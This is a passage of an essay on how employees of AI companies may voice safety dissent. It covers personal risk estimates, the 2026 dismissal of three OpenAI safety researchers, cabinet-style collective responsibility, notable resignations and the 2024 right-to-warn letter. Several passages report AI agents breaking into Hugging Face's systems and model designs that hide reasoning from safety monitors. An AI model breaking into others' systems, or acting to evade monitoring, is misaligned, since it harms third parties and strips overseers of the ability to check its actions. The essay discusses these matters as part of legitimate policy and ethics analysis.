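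None of the three posts includes a disclaimer like Marks's, but Balesni's "i think" and Korbak's "I'm" serve much the same purpose, since nobody could take "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" for a company announcement. Korbak also went further than the others because he criticised his employer's conduct, whereas someone could share Balesni's estimate and still think OpenAI is doing everything right. A disclaimer doesn't suit Korbak's remark well, because it separates a member's belief from the group's, and the group has no belief about whether Korbak is happy. A colleague might object instead that he complained in public at all, but a duty not to do that would have to come from loyalty or from a contract.

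### How the figure of 10 per cent travelled

Hubinger gave the estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade as his own view. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, attributed it to him and kept his words "I personally think". Other outlets also attributed the figure to him, but attributed the surrounding claims to his employer. Tom's Hardware, in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, attributes the warning to a researcher in the headline and opening, but later writes that Hubinger "casually admitted that Anthropic is not only worried" about human extinction but also lacks the tools to prevent it. Eastern Eye, in the headline of *Why are companies unable to do anything*, asks why companies do nothing "despite knowing" that AI could kill all humans within the next decade, but reports in the article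 that Hubinger personally believes the figure.

Neither outlet printed the number as Anthropic's own, but a reader who saw only the second headline could easily think the companies had made the estimate. Hubinger put a vague claim with "we" next to an exact one with "I", and anyone who combines the two would conclude that Anthropic believes the risk is more than 10%. Anthropic's own "more than 10%", from 2023, was about developers building broadly human-level AI, not about AI killing anyone.

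Balesni's number is the same as Hubinger's but has no time limit. Nolan points out that such figures are common in the field, so the match across two companies may not reflect a shared official estimate. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI.

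Hubinger could have made the confusion less likely by writing "people who build AI" instead of the first "we" and adding a preface, as Marks did. He couldn't have fully prevented it, because a headline that names Anthropic seldom has room for "in a personal capacity".

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Balesni, Korbak and Wang had all lost their jobs within about three weeks of their posts. Much of what is publicly known about September's events comes from a Wall Street Journal reconstruction published later in October, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

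The background is a technical dispute about how much of a model's reasoning people can read. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and safety staff read it to catch misbehaviour. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, co-authored by Wang and others, that urged companies to keep this reasoning readable. In the summer of 2026, workers at AI companies were discussing new designs for models that would write out less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid these designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal in August. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

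Meanwhile, Korbak was dealing with outsiders as part of his job. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, investigate the attack, and made Korbak the main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

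On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused. Within weeks, the company opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators told them they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read his Signal messages with the researchers. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

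The Journal broke the news on 1 October. OpenAI then confirmed that it had "parted ways with three individuals", whom it didn't name. It said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken the trust essential to its work.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on 8 October with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. They denied being The Information's source and said they didn't know who was. They argued that the article had damaged their own work, because they were trying to get several companies to agree on limits. They also mentioned rumours that somebody had shared a board-level memo, an allegation that nobody at OpenAI had put to them. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its most capable models, and to support open discussion between its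 safety staff and outside researchers. They also wanted written rules for working with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

From their letter, their posts and their later statements to the Journal, one can assemble what each says OpenAI told them:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
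| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and shared no company secrets |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

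OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (ETV Bharat, 2026) printed in full. They wrote that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They also said that the company would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, which implies that it did not consider these to be good-faith mistakes. OpenAI told Huo that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company spoke of a pattern of misconduct but that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

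The Journal's account added detail but did not settle the dispute. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, which leaves the company's objection unclear. Wang says she did not share the contents of the email with anyone. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages as a reason, and Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies passing confidential information to The Information.

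OpenAI has not publicly identified what information it says the three mishandled, who received it or which written policy they broke. It is also unclear who leaked the story about Astra and what happened to the other employees investigators questioned. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private whether or not its account is true, so its silence is weak evidence either way. OpenAI can't recover the disappearing messages, and the researchers can't use them to clear themselves.

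### Disclosure or dissent

If the researchers leaked confidential information, we can learn little from their case about whether an employee may disagree in her own name, since nobody thinks that speaking "in a personal capacity" entitles someone to hand over model designs. If OpenAI dismissed them for their opinions, it punished what it says it encourages, and its staff get no protection in practice from saying that a view is their own, whether or not doing so meets their obligations to colleagues.

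Some of the evidence supports the researchers' suspicion. All three were outspoken about safety, and Korbak and Balesni posted their sharpest remarks the same month security officers questioned them. They say they never received a written explanation. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning over several months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

Other evidence points to an ordinary leak investigation. The article that prompted it appeared on 1 September, more than a week before those posts, so the posts can't have started it. Wang was one of 394 OpenAI employees who signed a public letter about pacing AI development, so signing it can't by itself explain why she lost her job. On monitoring, the three were hardly dissenting from a stated position. Pachocki had himself warned publicly against racing into designs that nobody can monitor, and a research leader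 told staff in an internal memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. The blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI would have claimed to agree with them whether or not it did. That is true of the memo, but Pachocki gave his warning before the dismissals and the letter.

On balance the investigation looks real, but that doesn't show that any of the three leaked anything, and OpenAI could still have punished people selectively. To judge that, we would need to know whether it would also have dismissed an employee who had used Signal with Greenblatt in the same way, or opened the same email, but had never criticised the company. What happened to the other people it questioned might tell us. If some of them had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, the researchers' account would be much more plausible.

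Korbak's case also doesn't fit neatly into the category of disclosure outside approved channels. Greenblatt was working for METR on an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to, so Korbak may have used an unapproved app to contact an approved person. OpenAI could reasonably discipline someone for that, because an app on a personal phone is harder to secure and audit. But giving secrets to a reporter is a different offence, and "mishandled sensitive information" covers both.

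The researchers themselves mostly attribute their dismissals to objecting inside the company and cooperating with outsiders, more than to the September posts. Korbak attributes his firing to his internal warnings. Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, and Wang warned colleagues who "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups" that they could be next. The dismissals are therefore poor evidence that OpenAI punishes prefaced public dissent, and employees would probably be wrong to treat them as a simple lesson about posting on X.

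She may still stop posting. Suppose she values keeping her job at 100 units and a frank post at 2, since most of the post's benefit goes to other people. She does better to stay silent if she thinks the post has more than a 2% chance of getting her dismissed. She could think OpenAI's account is much more likely than the alternative and still put the chance above 2%. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues now say they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He has a stake in the matter, but the arithmetic makes it easy to believe him. According to thezvi, OpenAI should use costly or otherwise credible signals to show its staff that criticism is safe, because a company that meant to punish critics would also say that it welcomed them.

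### Rules for talking to outside evaluators

Clear rules would help with part of this, and Anthropic announced some on 15 October, a week after the researchers' letter, when it said it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can challenge these in public without revealing what they cover.

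According to UA.News's *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

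An Anthropic employee in Korbak's position would therefore have a named group of outsiders to whom she could speak frankly, and a list of subjects to avoid. He and his colleagues asked OpenAI for something close to this. But the list includes model architecture, the subject on which the OpenAI researchers most wanted outside scrutiny. If she thought that a new design would hide a model's reasoning from the people who monitor it, she could tell METR about her worry and perhaps show it how the model behaved, but she could not describe the design. Anthropic's reason for the exception, according to the Journal, is that such details have a high risk of leaking. The reason is serious, but the exception leaves METR dependent on the company for some of the facts that would show whether her worry was justified.

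These disclosure rules let an employee give METR evidence that she could not post on X, but they don't settle whether she may tell a journalist that she personally expects Anthropic's methods to fail.

OpenAI said later in October that it had run its own pilot with METR and Redwood, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued the company on 16 November, blaming the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. No court has yet tested the allegations, and as reported they concern the agents and OpenAI's safeguards, not the dismissals. The case could still bring into court internal records of the Hugging Face investigation,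 which included Korbak's dealings with METR.

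## Arguing inside, supporting the position outside, or resigning

An employee who says "personally, I doubt it" can disagree in public and keep her job, but British government ministers have to choose between the two. Under the *Ministerial Code*, the prime minister's published rules of conduct, ministers may argue freely in private but must maintain "a united front when decisions have been reached". If the researcher's company had the same rule, she could attack the assumption about current methods in meetings until the team settled on it. After that, she would have to resign or support it when the journalist called, even if she said she was speaking personally.

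### Collective responsibility and "disagree and commit"

The British rule is called collective responsibility and dates from the 18th century. According to the Institute for Government's *Collective responsibility*, it has two parts. Ministers' discussions before a decision stay confidential so that they can speak frankly. Once the cabinet agrees on a position, every minister must abide by it and vote with the government, or leave office. Under the Code, ministers also should not disclose one another's views on a decision or which level of committee made it.

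Robin Cook, then Leader of the House of Commons, argued in Tony Blair's cabinet against invading Iraq. He resigned on 17 March 2003 because he could not accept collective responsibility for the invasion, and that evening he told the Commons that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense of the term. Collective responsibility delayed his public dissent until he resigned, and people listened partly because he had given up his post.

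The business version is "disagree and commit", a phrase from Amazon's leadership principles. Amazon's leaders must challenge decisions they disagree with, then commit to them fully once the decision is made. Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, gave an example in his 2016 letter to shareholders. He doubted that a show proposed by Amazon's film studio was worth making, and he told the team so. They still wanted to go ahead, so he wrote back that he disagreed and committed. He then had to support the show, but he could still discuss his doubts, and he described them in the letter without naming the show.

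### The case for the rule

Confidentiality helps people argue frankly before a decision is made. Suppose the researcher's team meets again in June, after some ambiguous test results. A member who is only half sure that something is wrong will say so more readily if he knows it will stay in the room. If he expects a leak, he'll say only what he wouldn't mind seeing in print, and the team leader may make the next hard decision with only the two colleagues he trusts most. The Institute for Government warns that frequent leaks make ministers less willing to contribute honestly. This should matter to people who worry about AI, because a frank doubt inside the company may stop a dangerous release before any journalist has heard of the model.

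In a small group, the researcher can reveal other members' opinions even if she states only her own. If the five adopted the assumption by three votes to two, and both dissenters say publicly that they voted against it, everyone knows how the other three voted. Those three may vote more defensively next time. Hardly anyone could work this out in a company of several thousand people, so the argument applies much better to small teams and boards than to whole companies.

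A plan also needs people who carry it out properly. Suppose the team's experiments give a clear result only if all five members do their parts thoroughly, and a half-hearted member has an 80% chance of doing so. If all five are half-hearted, the chance of a clear result is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. When the experiments fail, nobody can tell whether the methods or the work was at fault. The researcher has as much reason as anyone to want a fair test, since only a fair test could prove her right. But she can put her full effort into the experiments and still tell the journalist that she expects them to fail. This argument supports committing to the plan, but it supports silence only if her public doubts would make her colleagues work less hard.

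Bezos recommended the phrase as a way to decide fast, and in the same letter he pointed out that many decisions are reversible. A studio, for example, can cancel a show. If the researcher thinks releasing the next model could do irreversible damage, she has good reason to want more argument before anyone commits.

The united front also gives outsiders someone to hold responsible. If each minister could claim to have opposed a policy that failed, voters would struggle to blame anybody. Under collective responsibility, they can blame the whole government. Similarly, when a company promises to hold back any model that fails certain tests, regulators need to know that the promise is the company's, and they can't rely on it if one executive confirms it and another says he doubts it. So executives should publicly agree about what the company will do. The researcher's estimate of whether the methods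 will work is different, because it isn't a promise on anyone's behalf.

Making dissenters resign also makes their dissent more believable, because few people would give up a good job for an opinion they don't hold. A strict rule might therefore give the public fewer but better warnings. However, resigning is harder for some employees than others. A senior researcher who has already sold a lot of stock can afford to leave on principle, while a junior one with a mortgage may not be able to, however good her evidence.

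### Ministers and researchers

Most British ministers don't make the policy they have to defend, just as most researchers have no say in their company's. The UK has more than a hundred ministers, only about two dozen of them in the cabinet, and under the Code the decisions of the cabinet and its committees bind them all. The rule even applies to parliamentary private secretaries, who assist ministers without belonging to the government and lose their posts if they vote against it.

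Junior ministers can hardly complain about this rule, since they knew it when they took office. OpenAI publicly asks for feedback from people who disagree with it, and Korbak wrote in September that he was very happy to be allowed to voice his unhappiness. Employees who joined a company that publicly invites disagreement haven't agreed to present a united front.

Ministers must also account to Parliament for their policies, and the prime minister expects any minister who knowingly misleads it to offer to resign. Opposition members question ministers regularly, and voters can remove the whole government at once. An AI company answers to its board and investors, and on some matters to regulators and courts. The people who would suffer if its models went badly wrong cannot question its researchers or vote it out. Hearing from an employee may be one of the few ways they can learn that the company's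 position is in dispute.

Another difference is that collective responsibility covers decisions, while many stated positions on safety are claims of fact. A minister who argued against a new runway and lost can honestly say that the government will build it. If she thinks the official forecast of passenger numbers is false, she can't honestly tell Parliament that it is true, and the Code forbids her to, since it requires ministers to give truthful information. "The methods will work" is more like the forecast than the decision to build. The researcher could therefore follow a cabinet-style rule about the decision to spend the year on current methods and still refuse to say that those methods will work.

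Resigning is also easier for ministers, who normally keep a seat in Parliament, where they can make speeches and usually draw a salary. A researcher who resigns loses her income and her access to the evidence, and has no guaranteed audience.

In these respects she resembles a civil servant more than a minister, since she advises on decisions that other people make. The British system gives some officials an option between obeying quietly and resigning. The head of a department, who is personally responsible for how it spends public money, must object in writing if a minister's proposal would breach the rules on propriety. If the minister insists, the official asks for a written instruction, obeys it, and sends the papers to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the government's accounts. A parliamentary committee can then see who was responsible. An AI company could similarly let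 its head of alignment demand a written order before it releases a model he considers unsafe, and send a copy to an outside evaluator. He would keep his job and the company would still present a single position in public, but the evaluator would know that he had objected.

British governments sometimes suspend the rule that ministers must not publicly contradict the government's position. David Cameron let ministers campaign on either side of the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, but held them to the government's position on all other EU business. A company could similarly let employees disagree in public about how likely AI is to kill everyone, while keeping the rule for product launches.

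Enforcement is uneven too. Boris Johnson, as foreign secretary, set out positions that weren't government policy, and Theresa May decided not to discipline him. In March 2019, eight members of her cabinet voted against a government motion on delaying Britain's exit. The Institute for Government attributes some of this leniency to a prime minister being in a weak position. A company with the same rule would probably punish dissent only from researchers it could replace.

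### Five people who left

Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have resigned and then explained themselves in public. Five of them held quite different jobs and made quite different complaints:

| Who left, and when | Role | Stated position contradicted | Confidential facts revealed | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Head of alignment at OpenAI | That OpenAI gave safety research the priority it had promised | Few: his team had struggled to get computing power | Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do |
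| Miles Brundage, October 2024 | Led OpenAI's team on readiness for AGI | None clearly | None known | OpenAI supported his move to independent research |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | None specific | None known | None reported |
| Jacob Coxon, 8 September 2026 in most reports | Trained new models at Anthropic, and before that at OpenAI | That a careful company should stay at the frontier | No company secrets, but he described colleagues' private fears | No immediate comment; Dario Amodei later said he mostly agreed |
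| David Robinson, October 2026 | Led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports | Iterative deployment | None known | OpenAI said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to |

Leike followed the cabinet rule almost exactly. According to Fortune (2025), he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership before he left. He then wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing power to the team he led with Ilya Sutskever, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. Lawfare, a legal news site, quotes Leike as saying that the team had been "struggling for compute". This disclosure was mild but useful, because outsiders had no other way to check whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge.

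Brundage's departure was gentler. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, describes Brundage's job as thinking about policies to help both the company and society. Brundage wrote that no leading company, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, but he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He also wanted to publish more freely. He made his sharper criticism, that OpenAI was rewriting its own history, about five months after he left.

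It is unclear whether Sharma dissented. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* describes a letter in which he was proud of his work and feared "a whole series of interconnected crises", only one of which was AI. Tech Brew (2026) quotes him on constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and reports that he planned to study poetry. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't say specifically why he was leaving. The letter could be a criticism of Anthropic, but it doesn't contradict anything the company had published.

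These five are a poor sample of the people who leave, because they all chose to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that its AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16 through people "individually giving up" (Fortune, 2024). Most of those who left published no explanation. Gizmodo lists further departures from OpenAI in 2026, including Josh Achiam, who had led its Mission Alignment team, and Johannes Heidecke, who ran its safety teams. Outsiders can't tell how many such people didn't believe a stated position and how many were tired or had a better offer.

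### Jacob Coxon and the missing remedy

Coxon was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for four months when he resigned. He specialized in pretraining, the stage at which a new model learns from huge amounts of data. Coxon's thread on X drew over 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

Coxon described both companies' safety work as inadequate to the pressure on it, but not as fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish translation, he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed the risks, while Anthropic's staff understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. He called this "a hubristic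 gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", according to Hajdari (2026) in *'A gamble with our lives'*. He was rejecting the argument about rivals that Anthropic uses to justify its place at the frontier. Unlike Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, who backed parts of his thread, did not clearly contradict their employer.

Coxon's evidence was limited. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* recounts an Axios interview in which he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He expected this to happen as the race grew tighter. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. An economist outside the company could make the same prediction about incentives, but Coxon was better placed than outsiders to report what his colleagues believed.

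Forlini complains that Coxon's posts were vague and offered no proof. He named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and shared no emails showing that leaders had ignored a warning. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that Coxon revealed no non-public information and so wasn't blowing the whistle on anyone. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon also rejects the label of whistleblower and thinks he only said in public what AI researchers discuss privately.

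By asking for emails, the critics are asking a man who dissented to disclose as well, which would probably have broken his duty of confidentiality. It is a bit unfair to hold this against him without arguing that he should have broken it. Their complaint that he proposed no remedy is partly wrong. Hajdari reports that the researcher thought agreements on pace between American companies had become more viable, and that avoiding a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also told the Wall Street Journal, as Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays, that no company could build such systems responsibly without government action or a coordinated slowdown. But he didn't say who would enforce a ban or when it would end. This is a weakness because Anthropic had already told the public that AI might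 be catastrophic, so repeating that warning adds little unless it comes with a reason to act differently.

Forlini also sees a use for the vagueness, because other researchers may find it easier to speak if they don't feel they must prove everything they say.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company immediately responded. Amodei later said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Within days, leaders of rival companies had called for slower development. Coxon's resignation may have hastened these calls, but the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed people, and nobody can say how much either contributed.

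Coxon's fears are easier to believe because he gave up Anthropic stock by leaving. The company's staff must stay six months before any of their stock vests, and he left after four. But he kept his OpenAI stock. When a Stanford professor asked him why, he answered, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Keeping it makes his sacrifice smaller, though it hardly suggests that he invented his fears, since bad news about AI could lower the stock's value.

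### David Robinson and trial and error

Robinson resigned from OpenAI about three weeks after Coxon left Anthropic, and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the rules the company uses to test models for dangerous abilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches.

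Robinson criticized iterative deployment, which OpenAI says makes later models safer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He and OpenAI could both be right. Suppose OpenAI learns enough from each generation of models to halve the number of serious failures in the next, but each failure does three times as much damage. Total damage would then grow by half with every generation, even though the company is getting better at preventing failures.

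OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. If that's true, it limits how bad a failure can get. But OpenAI would have to recognize before a release that it can't control a model. A company that discovers problems mainly by running its models may not find out it has lost control until a failure happens.

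Unlike Coxon, Robinson was fairly specific about what should change. The Financial Express reports that he wanted leading AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he also wanted them to wait for "new science" before building significantly more capable systems, so that models make safe choices when nobody is looking. That would mean a pause of unknown length. He blamed the company's culture more than its rules and pointed to the Hugging Face attack, which was already public.

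The argue-or-resign rule suits Robinson's job better than Coxon's. Someone who leads the writing of a company's safety reports states its position as part of the job. If he had published the Atlantic essay and then signed off the next report, readers would have wondered which to believe, and a note saying he wrote the essay "in a personal capacity" would not have helped them much. A researcher who trains models and never speaks for the company can contradict its position without undermining her own work.

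He resigned within days of the news that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, but Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the two events.

### What a company loses when its critics leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. In one of his examples, a public school declines, and the parents who care most about education are the first to move their children to private schools. Those parents would also have fought hardest to improve the public school.

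The same thing can happen to a research team. Suppose the five members give the current methods a 20, 30, 50, 70 and 80% chance of working, an average of 50%. If the two most worried members resign, the average rises to 67%, although the remaining three have learned nothing new. The company will probably replace the two who left with people who find its position plausible, and the average will rise again.

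In Hirschman's account, loyalty makes people try voice before exit, and managers pay more attention to voice when they think the speaker might leave. The argue-or-resign rule preserves both effects. But it also forbids people to dissent publicly while they stay, and some worried employees would rather quit than accept that. Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of Coxon's thread without resigning. Under cabinet rules, Anthropic would have had to silence him or lose him.

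How much a company loses from a resignation depends on who leaves. OpenAI dissolved Leike and Sutskever's team almost immediately after they left, and so lost an entire group of internal critics. Anthropic lost much less when Coxon left, since he had been there for four months and didn't work on safety. Even so, he later told the audience at Stanford that he wasn't sure he had made the right decision, because he might have had more impact "by staying and doing safety research". He left open the possibility of going back.

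Hirschman also saw that some exits are incomplete. Unlike a customer who changes her brand of soap, an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. Similarly, an AI company's models are just as dangerous to a researcher after she leaves. Hirschman discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in office, and thought that people in their position easily overrate how much they achieve by staying. But for a researcher who hopes to change what the company does, leaving quietly is usually the worst option, because the company loses a critic and the public learns nothing.

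### Whether resigning ends the commitment

On Gilbert's theory, no party can cancel a joint commitment alone. José can't free himself from his walk with Marta by announcing that he quits. So it seems the researcher can't free herself from the team's view by resigning from the company, unless her four colleagues agree. Her employer's acceptance of the resignation wouldn't be enough, because the commitment is to her colleagues.

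If the commitment continued after an employee left, the results would be odd. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and the two companies' positions on safety differ. If he had been party to both positions, he would have owed support to each for the rest of his life. Gilbert could reply that people often belong to groups with conflicting views, like the court and the poetry group in her examples, and express each view in its own setting. But a former employee no longer speaks as a member in any setting, so a commitment that survived her departure would apply to almost nothing she said.

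The simpler explanation is that everyone on the team knew from the start that members come and go. Patty and Fred understood that either could stop walking at any time, and colleagues who work under ordinary contracts presumably have a similar understanding about leaving, so they concurred in advance. That concurrence covers the team's belief about its methods, which the five hold as members of the team, but not everything they might have agreed. If all five had said in January, "Whatever happens, none of us will ever talk to the press about this," the commitment would not depend on membership, and the researcher would still need her colleagues' concurrence to end it.

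British practice divides a former minister's duties along similar lines. Cook could attack the government's policy on the day he resigned, so his duty of unity ended with his office. His duty of confidentiality lasted longer. Under the Code, former ministers must still follow the Radcliffe Rules of 1976, which require them to submit their memoirs to the Cabinet Secretary and normally wait 15 years before describing confidential dealings with colleagues. This duty also weakens with time. In 1975, an English court refused to block publication of the former minister Richard Crossman's diaries because the cabinet discussions in them were about ten years old.

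If the same division holds for AI companies, the researcher may tell the journalist after leaving the company that the methods will probably fail, but not which of her colleagues agreed with her in January, because they spoke in confidence. Coxon came close to breaking such a confidence when he wrote that executives and senior researchers voice fears in private that they tone down for the press. He named nobody, and Hubinger and Marks soon confirmed much of what he wrote, so he probably wronged no one. The same remark from someone on a team of five would point to four identifiable colleagues.

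She could settle most of this before she goes by asking the other four whether she can say that the team was divided. If they agree, she has the concurrence that Gilbert requires. If they refuse, she can still tell the journalist her own view.

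## The case for a right or a duty to warn

Suppose the researcher doubts the current methods because of test results that nobody outside the company has seen. She can tell the journalist that she gives the methods one chance in five, but without the results he has little reason to trust her figure over the company's assurance. Some employees of AI companies have argued that they should be free to give the public information as well as their opinions. Philosophers who write about whistleblowing also ask whether an employee who knows of a danger has a duty to reveal it, since a serious enough danger could outweigh what she owes her colleagues.

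### The letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind and had earlier been at Anthropic. The other six, all from OpenAI, signed anonymously, and four of them still worked there. Nanda was therefore the only one of the five current employees to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

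It appeared shortly after leaked documents revealed exit agreements that stopped people who left OpenAI from criticising it. According to VentureBeat, Kokotajlo had given up equity he had already earned so that he could criticise the company.

AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. In 2024, the signatories wrote, the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. The signatories didn't trust all the companies to volunteer it, because avoiding oversight is profitable, and they doubted that specially designed corporate structures would change that. Until governments could oversee the companies effectively, they argued, the public would depend largely on current and former employees to hold the companies to account.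 But broad confidentiality agreements prevented these employees from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies themselves.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* didn't have to prove that AI is dangerous, because its signatories could quote their employers. Its notes include OpenAI's statement that it would operate as if the risks of AGI "are existential", and similar passages from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The signatories therefore accepted what the companies had said about the risks, but doubted that the companies would tell the public enough about them.

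They also thought ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow, since it focuses on illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, partly disagreed. Whistleblower Network News reported his view that about 45 American states, including California, have public-policy exceptions that can protect an employee who warns the authorities of a possible catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law. If Kohn is right, going to a regulator was safer for the signatories than they thought, but the researcher might still not be safe in going to a journalist.

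The argument gives good reason to believe that outsiders need information from inside the companies, but it has less bearing on whether any one employee can judge which information outsiders need, or whether releasing it will do more good than harm.

### What the four principles would protect

The signatories asked the companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits, such as shares an employee has already earned. This protects dissent, since the researcher could keep her shares after telling the journalist that the methods will probably fail. But the principle rules out only financial punishment, so on its own it would not stop the company from dismissing her.

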